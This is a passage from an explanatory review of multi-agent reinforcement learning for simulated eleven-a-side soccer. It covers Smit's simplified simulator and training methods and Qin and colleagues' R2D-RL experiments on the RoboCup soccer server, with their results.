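| Moving the ball | The player pushes it with its body or hits it with a leg on either side | A separate kick command |
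| Ball reaches the sideline | It bounces back | Throw-in |
| Stamina and fouls | None | Both |
| Messages between teammates | None | Ten characters |
| Field of view | Always 180 degrees | Narrower views arrive more often |

Players in the simpler game can touch the ball but not one another. Smit made the goals larger so that a team could not block its own goal completely. Each player receives its own position, the time left and its starting place in the formation, along with the positions, speeds and latest actions of the players in front of it.

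The game keeps three of RoboCup's main difficulties: 22 players act at once, their controls are continuous, and they see only part of the field. But some of its simplifications affect tactics as well as the simulator's speed. Players can sprint all game without tiring, and a wild kick towards the sideline never gives the opponents a throw-in. Qin and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark keeps the soccer server, say Smit's design gives up some of the simulator's complexity to make training practical.

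### Learning to score, then learning from goals alone

At first, players that move at random almost never score. Smit therefore gave each player a temporary shaped reward:

reward = goal + 0.1 × ball's speed towards the opponents' goal + 0.05 × own speed towards the ball

The first term is 1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 otherwise. Once the team scored in more than 75 per cent of its games, Smit removed the other two terms, so the players learned from goals alone. Reaching that point took less than 2 per cent of the training time, or about an hour out of 55.

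Each training game lasted 400 steps. Smit used a discount factor of 0.999, so even events late in a game keep most of their weight. At kick-off, a goal on the last step counts for 67 per cent of its undiscounted value.

All eleven players share one policy network, which also receives the player's starting place. The learning algorithm is a version of MAPPO in which Smit halved PPO's usual limit on changes to an action's probability, from 20 to 10 per cent. For a move that needs all eleven players, this reduces the compound increase in probability from the factor of 7.4 calculated earlier to about 2.9.

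A team of eleven produces eleven sets of observations at every step, but Smit points out that observations from the same game are much more alike than those from different games, so the extra observations do not fully make up for the slower simulation. Ten copies of the simulator therefore ran in parallel on the processor while the graphics card updated the network. After many software improvements, they could play 100 games in about 58 seconds. At that rate they could produce up to 140 million steps in 55 hours, nearly five times the practice that Qin and colleagues' teams had, though the learner may not have used all of those steps.

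### Attention over the visible players

The number of players in view changes from step to step, but an ordinary neural network needs a fixed-length input. Smit first gave each player 91 evenly spaced lines of sight, each detecting the first object it hit. This worked in two-against-two games, but it was slow to calculate, and a player could miss a ball that lay between two lines.

The final system uses *attention*. For each visible player, the network calculates a list of numbers and a score for how relevant that player is at the moment. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

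weight = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over all visible players

The weighted average of the lists then goes to the rest of the network. Suppose two players are in view, with scores of 2 and 0 and weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a third player with a score of 1 comes into view, the weights become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, but the averaged list stays the same length. Smit's network does this with several sets of scores at once, and it has a memory for players that have gone out of view.

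The computation grows in proportion to the number of players. DeepMind's humanoid system compared players in pairs, which takes little computation in a game of four. For a player who sees all 21 others, that method would require processing 210 pairs instead of 21 separate lists.

### An opponent that changes slowly

In plain self-play, a team may get worse without its win rate falling. If both sides use the same network and an update makes their defending worse, each still wins about half its games. The team may also lose the ability to beat earlier styles of play, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycles described above.

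Smit's main answer is an opponent whose network is a running average of the learner's past networks, a technique called *Polyak averaging*. After each update,

opponent's parameters = 0.01 × learner's parameters + 0.99 × opponent's parameters

After 100 updates, the opponent's original parameters make up about 37 per cent of the mixture. Smit freezes the opponent while the learner's average result against it is 0.55 or lower, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

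The idea comes from fictitious play, which averages past strategies. Averaging parameters takes much less computation than averaging strategies but is only a rough substitute. If one past network always attacked on the left and another on the right, a network with their averaged parameters would not necessarily alternate between the two. Smit acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

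As an alternative, Smit saved a copy of the learner every ten rounds of training and drew opponents from this pool. The chance of drawing a copy was proportional to the square of its win rate against the current team, similar to TiZero's rule. Smit held each new copy's win rate at 0.5 until it had played 100 games, so that one early defeat could not remove it from training. Teams that trained against the pool learned slightly more slowly, and their results varied more from run to run. Smit suggests that the pool might be better against stronger opponents, because a team that trains against a single averaged opponent prepares for only one style.

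### Three algorithms that collapsed

PPO as Smit used it gives every player on a team the same credit. If ten players do well and one loses the ball, the algorithm may discourage all eleven. Smit tried three algorithms that were meant to judge players individually:

- **MA-DDPG** resembles the actor-and-critic method that Hausknecht and Stone used for their single attacker, but its critic takes in the actions of all the players.
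- **MA-D4PG** works in the same way, but its critic predicts a range of possible results instead of only the average.
- **Hybrid PPO**, Smit's own design, credits a player with the difference between the critic's value for the action taken and its value for the player's average action. If the two values are 0.30 and 0.22, the credit is 0.08, whatever the final score.

All three algorithms beat a hand-written team of ball-chasers at some point in training and then collapsed. MA-DDPG reached the highest level but was the least stable. MA-D4PG lasted about 40 hours and hybrid PPO about 100.

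Smit guesses that the critic had too much to learn, since it had to account for every player's actions as well as their positions while both teams kept changing. This is consistent with Kuba and colleagues' proof that individual credit removes the effect of team size, because the proof assumes exact value estimates. Smit's result does not show that individual credit is a bad idea, and Smit thinks such methods might yet overtake PPO.

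The collapses also make it harder to judge how stable the successful method is. Smit's main runs with ordinary PPO ended after 55 hours, when hybrid PPO was still learning well. The comparison would be stronger if both algorithms had run for the same time.

### Results after 55 hours

Smit tested the team against hand-written opponents but never trained it against them. In one opposing team, the ball-chasers, every player runs to the ball and kicks it towards the goal. A second, role-based team has attackers who do the same and defenders who form a semicircle in front of their own goal. When the ball comes near, the defenders try to kick it towards the side of the field.

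The third test opponent was the best team from three runs of two-against-two training. In that training, players started each game in random positions so that they would experience the whole field. On average over three runs, the team trained eleven against eleven overtook the ball-chasers after 18 hours, the role-based team after 31 and the two-against-two team after 45.

Smit then had the best example of each learned team play 500 eleven-a-side games against each opponent. The table shows each team's average result against the opponent at the top of the column.

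| Team | Ball-chasers | Role-based | Trained 2 against 2 | Trained 11 against 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-chasers | – | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Role-based | 0.64 | – | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained 2 against 2 | 0.65 | 0.59 | – | 0.38 |
| Trained 11 against 11 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 | – |

The standard error of each average is about 0.02, so luck in the games cannot explain the order of the teams. Some of the gaps could still come from luck in training, because there were only three runs and the table includes only the best. The four teams do not form a cycle, which fits the idea that better ball control and basic positioning help against any opponent at this level.

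The result of 0.62 is good evidence that practice in the full game helps. The smaller game runs faster, so the two-against-two team probably played more practice games in its 55 hours, and it still lost. However, its players had never met more than three others at once. Smit tried showing them only three players at a time in the large games, which made little difference, but the full game was still new to them.

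The comparison therefore favours direct training over using a small-game policy unchanged, but it doesn't show that training should start with 22 players. Smit also tried starting with one player a side and adding more, but this approach needs a fixed opponent for deciding when to add players, and training may become unstable when the number suddenly changes. Smit suggests training on several team sizes at once, so that players learn ball skills in small games and positioning in large ones.

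Smit also tested two altered versions of the system. The team never improved when an ordinary network replaced attention. It still improved, but more slowly, when the current policy replaced the slowly averaged opponent and freezing was removed. Because the second version changed both features at once, it does not show which one helped. Smit took the middle of three runs for the full system, but seems to have run each altered version only once. Attention made such a large difference that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the benefit of the averaged opponent is less certain.

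### Did the players learn positions?

Maps of where each player spent its time show that players trained two against two soon left their starting places, and the midfielders and attackers usually charged at the ball. Players trained eleven against eleven stayed closer to where they began. In recorded games, they sometimes split into a group near the ball and a group that stayed back to defend. Smit observed that players far from the ball moved more slowly, which naturally produced the two groups.

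Smit also measured how each team moved in 500 games against the team trained eleven against eleven.

| Team | Average distance between teammates | Average distance from the ball | Distance from own goal to nearest teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 28.5 m | 34.9 m | 5.5 m |
| Ball-chasers | 8.4 m | 16.6 m | 35.6 m |
| Role-based | 30.7 m | 30.8 m | 10.3 m |
| Trained 2 against 2 | 8.6 m | 16.4 m | 31.3 m |
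| Trained 11 against 11 | 26.9 m | 31.9 m | 19.9 m |

On these measures, the two-against-two team looks almost exactly like the ball-chasers. The eleven-against-eleven team is about three times as spread out and usually has a player much closer to its own goal.

But players that move at random are just as spread out. The simulator puts every player in formation at kick-off and after each goal, so in a 400-step game a team can stay spread out by not running far. The maps therefore show that the players learned not to chase the ball all the time, an important part of team play, but they are weaker evidence that players moved to useful places as the game changed. Counting completed passes, or how often a defender moved to cover a dangerous opponent, would have tested this more directly.

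The hand-written opponents are also weak. Neither has a passing routine, and the role-based team's attackers simply chase the ball. Smit did not test the learned team against HELIOS-base or any competition team, and judged that its positioning and passing still fell well short of ordinary soccer strategy. More training helped, but less and less. Li and colleagues include the work among studies whose learned teams beat simple scripts but did not show good team play in games larger than three against three.

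### Seven days on the soccer server

Finally, Smit trained a team of eleven on RoboCup's own server, with the same settings and the slowly averaged opponent. Much like Hausknecht and Stone's attacker, each player chose whether to dash, kick, turn, tackle or do nothing, and set the command's power and direction. Existing code calculated each player's position from the landmarks in view, but the players had no ready-made passes or runs, so this was close to end-to-end learning in the strict sense.

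Smit still simplified the game. He replaced the goalkeeper with an ordinary player, and players always looked straight ahead with a 90-degree view. In the first phase of training, the ball bounced off the sidelines, because a random opponent would rarely have taken a throw-in, stalling the game. Smit restored throw-ins after removing the shaped reward. Each training game again lasted 400 steps, or 40 seconds of a ten-minute match.

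The test opponent was another team of ball-chasers. After seven days of training, the learners' average result against it had risen to about 0.06 at best. Even if all of those points came from draws, they were still losing at least 88 per cent of their games. The learners also mostly chased the ball and had not learned to hold positions. Smit found that actions had to be more precise than in the simpler game, so the team rarely scored until its actions became less random.

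Much of the gap may be due to lack of practice. The soccer server runs at one fourteenth of the speed of Smit's simulator, so seven days on the server provide about as much play as 12 hours in the simulator, where the team needed 18 hours to overtake the ball-chasers. Matching the full 55 hours would take about 32 days on the server. It is therefore unclear whether the method would have produced a competent team there with another 25 days of training.

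Smit saw no collapse during the seven days and took this as a sign that the method's stability carries over to RoboCup. This is weak evidence, because the team got little practice in that time and had not yet learned much that it could lose.

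## Full matches on the RoboCup server

Smit (2022) trained a team on the soccer server for a week and saw "steady improvement", but the team still lost to simple ball-chasers. In June 2026 Qin and colleagues released R2D-RL, software that connects the server to Python learning programs, and used it to train full teams both with and without ready-made actions. After 30 million steps, their best teams lost to HELIOS-base by an average of nearly 13 goals in games about half as long as a regular match. The players had a lot of help from hand-written code and a simplified simulation, but very little practice.

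### Making the server wait

A learning program cannot always send its commands within the 100 milliseconds that a tournament server allows. PPO, for example, regularly pauses to update its networks, and the server would continue the match while the players did nothing.

Commands that arrive slightly late can make the learner match results to the wrong situations. If number 8 decides to kick in cycle 200 but its command reaches the server in cycle 201, after the ball has moved, the learner would record the result as if the kick had happened in cycle 200. With eleven players, some commands might arrive on time and others late, so the learner would evaluate a combination of actions that never occurred in the same cycle.

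Training software also has to connect learning programs in Python to players written in C++. Half Field Offense did this only for play on half the field. The framework by Zare and colleagues covers full matches and includes sample code for reinforcement learning, but they did not report training a team with it. Qin and colleagues presented R2D-RL as a way to make full matches available to learning programs in Python.

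R2D-RL keeps the original server and runs each player as a separate program based on HELIOS-base. Each learning player shares a block of memory with the Python program, and three counters keep them in step:

1. The player writes down its observation and its list of legal actions, then raises its observation counter, for example from 499 to 500.
2. The Python program waits until every learning player has a new observation, then passes all the observations to the policy.
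3. It writes an action for each player and sets that player's action counter to 500.
4. The player carries out the action and sets its "done" counter to 500. The Python program waits for all the players to do this before it continues.

The server also has a synchronous mode, in which it waits for the players before advancing. R2D-RL extends the time limits in this mode so that a slow network does not miss a cycle. Each cycle still represents 100 milliseconds of game time, however long it takes to run. In a test of 1,000 full-match cycles, half took no more than about 6 milliseconds, and 99 per cent took less than 13. The longest took 412 milliseconds because some of the programs had to recover from a delay. A tournament server would not wait that long, so a team trained this way would need a strict time limit and a fallback action before it could compete.

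Errors in this kind of synchronisation can distort training without stopping it. Qin and colleagues fixed one such error and retrained their full-match teams. The results below are for the retrained teams.

### What the players see and choose

Each player receives 97 numbers from its own HELIOS-base world model, mainly the positions and velocities of itself, the ball and the other players. For the full matches, Qin and colleagues rounded distances so finely that measurements were practically exact. They also removed the random noise from movement and kicks, relaxed the stamina limits and gave all players the same physical abilities. Players still had a limited field of view.

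The 97 numbers leave out some useful information. If the world model has no valid position for a player, R2D-RL fills that player's entries with zeros. In the server's coordinates, zeros also describe a player standing still on the centre spot, and nothing else in the input distinguishes the two cases. The input also omits the age of remembered positions and the identity of each teammate, and the stamina entry is always 1.

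In every cycle, the policy acts either through named actions, which HELIOS-base carries out, or through the simulator's own commands to turn, dash, kick or catch.

| Decision | Named actions | Simulator commands |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a pass | HELIOS-base, after the policy chooses the type of pass | The policy, through the power and angle of the kick |
| Who may intercept a loose ball | HELIOS-base selects the player | Any player can run to the ball |
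| When to shoot | HELIOS-base forces a shot whenever its shooting conditions hold | The policy |
| Where to run without the ball | The policy, in one of four directions | The policy, by turning and dashing |
| Kick-offs, free kicks and other restarts | HELIOS-base | HELIOS-base |

HELIOS-base limits the choices with an *action mask*, a list of the actions a player may use at that moment. The mask excludes impossible actions, such as a pass by a player without the ball. It also enforces the shooting rule by removing every other action when HELIOS-base finds a good shot.

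The command interface offers fewer commands than the server does. Players can only dash forwards. They also cannot tackle, because the unpredictable results of tackling disrupted learning to keep the ball. A player within reach of the ball can only kick it, unless the player is a goalkeeper in a position to catch. This means a player cannot turn with the ball at its feet, and to dribble it has to kick the ball out of reach and run after it. Neither interface lets the policy decide where to look or what to say to teammates.

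### A capped reward for moving the ball forward

Besides the usual shared reward for goals, Qin and colleagues used a shaped reward based on *expected possession value*, an estimate of the value of having the ball at a given place on the field. They took the values from a public grid made for human football, which divides the field into 1,600 cells with values from 0 to 0.5714.

The team earns the extra reward when one of its players can kick the ball and the ball is in a more valuable cell than any the team has reached before in that episode:

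progress reward = α × (value of the ball's cell − highest value so far)

The multiplier α is 1 in full matches and 2 in the exercises near goal. When the team scores, it also receives the remaining difference between its highest value and 0.5714. For example, with α = 1, an episode might go as follows:

| Event | Value of the ball's cell | Highest value so far | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
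| The episode starts | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |
| The team carries the ball forward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| It loses the ball and wins it back near its own goal | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| It passes the ball to the edge of the penalty area | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| It scores | – | 0.5714 | 0.4514 |

The total is 0.5514 for any route to the goal. As with the checkpoint reward in Google Research Football, a team cannot earn more by moving the ball back and forth.

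In a full match, however, the highest value carries over for all 3,000 steps, even when a goal or a restart begins a new attack. If the team in the example had lost the ball at the edge of the penalty area, a later attack that reached a cell worth 0.10 would have earned no progress reward. After its first goal, a team earns no more progress reward until the next episode. Qin and colleagues have not tested whether resetting the highest value more often would help.

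The researchers checked whether values from human football suit the simulator, using 510 games in which HELIOS-base played itself. Possessions that passed through the least valuable tenth of the grid led to a goal 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent for the most valuable tenth. The grid therefore ranks positions sensibly for a team that can already pass and shoot, but a beginner team may gain much less from having the ball near the goal.

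### From one attacker to several

Before the full matches, Qin and colleagues trained attackers in five exercises near the goal. An attack ended when the attackers scored or lost possession, when the ball left the field, or when a time limit of 20 or 30 seconds ran out. HELIOS-base controlled the active defenders and goalkeepers.

They used MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX with named actions. For simulator commands they used ParaDQN, in which one network outputs the power and angle for each command and another estimates how good each resulting command would be. The table gives the percentage of attacks that ended in a goal when the attackers had both the progress reward and the action mask, averaged over three training runs, each tested on 50 attacks. For QMIX, the results of individual runs are in brackets where available.

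| Exercise | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | ParaDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Goal: one attacker, no opponent | 100 | 94 | 95 | 100 |
| Blocked Shot: one attacker against a goalkeeper | 77 | 66 | 61 (96, 86, 0) | 28 |
| Support Option: several attackers, with a teammate in support | 71 | 71 | 29 (86, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Passing Lane: several attackers who need to open a line for a pass | 51 | 55 | 50 (66, 84, 0) | 0 |
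| Compact Defense: several attackers against a tight defence | 31 | 32 | 49 (42, 48, 56) | 0 |

QMIX's results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In the Support Option exercise, one run scored in 86 per cent of attacks and the other two never scored. Qin and colleagues suggest that QMIX depends on finding a successful attack early in training. MAPPO and IPPO gave more consistent results in these tests.

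ParaDQN learned to score in an empty goal but hardly ever scored with teammates. It had to discover useful kicks and runs while learning to combine them with other players' actions. A lone attacker's success with simulator commands is therefore weak evidence that a group can learn the same way, at least in 5 million training steps.

The hand-written mask also accounts for some of the success with named actions. Without it, no method scored in more than 1 per cent of attacks in Compact Defense. In the Blocked Shot exercise, QMIX without the mask sometimes kept dribbling until the goalkeeper could catch the ball, even when it could have shot earlier. The mask prevented this by forcing the shot.

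The mask didn't always help. With the progress reward, IPPO scored in 89 per cent of Blocked Shot attacks without the mask and 66 per cent with it. Without the mask, IPPO may have learned to wait for better chances than those at which HELIOS-base makes a player shoot. But removing the mask also allows impossible actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shooting rule.

### Eleven against eleven

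In the full matches, one shared network controlled all eleven players on a team, including the goalkeeper. The opponent was always HELIOS-base, which is far weaker than the HELIOS team that RoboCup lists as its 2026 runner-up. Each game lasted 3,000 steps of open play.

Qin and colleagues trained each method three times for 30 million steps, then tested each trained team in 50 games. They also tested players that chose at random among their legal actions. The progress column gives the average difference between the value of the ball's starting position and the highest value the team reached.

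| Team | Interface | Average goal difference | Standard deviation between runs | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Named actions | −19.47 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| MAPPO | Named actions | −12.83 | 3.68 | 0.024 |
| IPPO | Named actions | −12.71 | 2.71 | 0.035 |
| QMIX | Named actions | −22.78 | 3.16 | 0.007 |
| Random | Simulator commands | −31.18 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| ParaDQN | Simulator commands | −26.22 | 2.11 | 0.001 |

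MAPPO scored two goals in 150 games and IPPO three, while QMIX and ParaDQN scored none. The teams' results therefore differed almost entirely in how many goals they conceded. MAPPO conceded a goal about every 23 seconds, while random players using the same interface conceded one every 15 seconds. When HELIOS-base played itself in the 510 games used to check the grid, the two sides together scored less than one goal per game.

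IPPO moved the ball to better positions than random players did, but its progress was less than a tenth of the 0.404 that HELIOS-base achieved against itself in earlier tests. IPPO's players could sometimes work together. In one recorded game, they won the ball, passed it and moved it towards the opponents' half.

With three runs per method, none of the four methods differs from random play at the 5 per cent significance level in a standard t-test, so it is hard to be sure that any single method learned something. However, MAPPO and IPPO are nearly the same algorithm, and their six runs together improved on random play by an average of 6.7 goals, or about 4.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. QMIX did worse than random play, but with so few runs this could be chance.

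One likely reason the teams learned to concede less but not to attack is that the progress reward was small compared with the penalty for conceding. In the test games, progress made up 0.19 per cent of the total size of MAPPO's rewards and 0.27 per cent of IPPO's, and nearly all the rest came from goals conceded. On average, IPPO would have needed about 29 games of progress rewards to offset a single conceded goal, so a team could gain more by delaying the next goal against it than by taking the ball forward.

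### Players that drift away

Recordings showed that players far from the ball often kept moving in one or two directions and did not hold a team shape. Qin and colleagues attribute this to MAPPO and IPPO choosing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities in training, but always taking the most probable action in the tests.

Suppose a midfielder's policy assigns a probability of 26 per cent to moving up the screen, 25 per cent each to moving left and right, and 24 per cent to moving down. In training, these moves nearly cancel out and the midfielder stays close to its place in the formation. In a test, it moves up in every cycle. From the middle of the field at full speed, it would be near the touchline in less than four seconds. The mask then removes that direction because it would take the player off the pitch, so the player switches to its next most probable move.

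QMIX players also took the action with the highest estimated value and showed the same drift. This could help explain why QMIX did worse than random players, who change direction so often that they roughly keep their formation. In all the published tests, the learned teams always took their top-ranked action. Testing the MAPPO and IPPO teams with actions sampled at random from their policies would show how many of the goals they conceded were due to drifting.

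The drift also suggests that the players had not learned positioning. With named actions, HELIOS-base already chose the receiver of a pass, the player who could intercept and the moment to shoot. It did not choose where the other players should stand, because Qin and colleagues had replaced its formation-based movement, which was unsuitable as a simple movement control, with the four directions. The players therefore had to learn for themselves the positioning that hand-designed teams get from a formation.

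Shared rewards make positioning particularly hard to learn. A full-back earns nothing for staying in place and preventing an attack, and if it wanders off and the opponents score at the other end of the field, it receives the same −1 as its teammates. The progress reward depends only on the ball's position, so it gives no direct credit for a useful run or for covering a dangerous opponent.

None of the learned policies developed clear goalkeeping behaviour in the penalty area, although the goalkeeper's task is quite different from that of the ten teammates it shared a network with. ParaDQN's players did not learn even basic movement and often stood nearly still or turned on the spot.

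### Too little practice or too hard a game?

The size of the defeats can look like strong evidence against learning a full match. Qin and colleagues had practically removed noise from observations and movement, so it cannot have caused the losses. Tired players and badly taken free kicks are also unlikely explanations, and the players had as long as they needed to choose an action. The teams with named actions did not have to learn how to kick or run to a moving ball, but they still lost heavily to code far below tournament standard.

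But the help did not cover positioning or goalkeeping, and the observations left out some of the information that HELIOS-base's own players use. The learners also had little practice to make up for these gaps, only 30 million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 3,000 steps each. In separate speed tests with 12 matches running in parallel, MAPPO completed about 155 steps per second, including learning. At that rate, 30 million steps take about 54 hours. The reported runs used only two parallel matches, so they probably took longer.

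In Google Research Football, Song and colleagues' teams took 100 million steps to win about half their matches against a hand-written opponent, and Kurach and colleagues' IMPALA learner was still losing to the hard bot after 20 million. The game differs too much from the soccer server for these results to predict how long a RoboCup team would need, but they do show that a team still losing after 30 million steps may be at an early stage of training.

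Running only two matches at once may also have made learning less reliable, because the data for each update had little variety. Qin and colleagues adjusted some settings for particular tasks but did not search systematically for good ones. They describe the teams as initial baselines, not estimates of the best that learning can achieve.

Training did not use self-play, which R2D-RL does not yet support. A team that trains against its test opponent doesn't need to prepare for others, so the lack of self-play matters less for the result against HELIOS-base. However, even a winning team might have learned only how to beat HELIOS-base.

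The lack of a curriculum like TiZero's was probably a greater handicap. From the first game, the untrained agents faced an opponent that scored several times a minute, so they had few chances to practise attacking. R2D-RL can place the ball and players anywhere, and its observations have the same format in the exercises and the full match, so a team could learn to score in the exercises before moving on to full matches. However, the results with several attackers suggest that even the exercises would need better methods or more training.

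The defeats are therefore good evidence that standard algorithms do not quickly learn full-team soccer on the server, even with ready-made skills, but weak evidence about what longer training would achieve. With more training, the players might improve steadily, or they might get stuck because the reward gives them no direct signal about where to stand. Testing the same teams after 100 million, 300 million and a billion steps would help to distinguish these possibilities, especially if players in a second group of teams could also choose to run to their places in a hand-written formation.

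Such an experiment would be slow but possible. At MAPPO's measured speed, one machine running 12 matches in parallel would take about 75 days to complete a billion steps. Each match runs at only about 13 steps per second, hardly faster than real time. No later attempt to train full teams on the soccer server seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest result is still the win by Li and colleagues over HELIOS-base, with three players a side in their own simulator.
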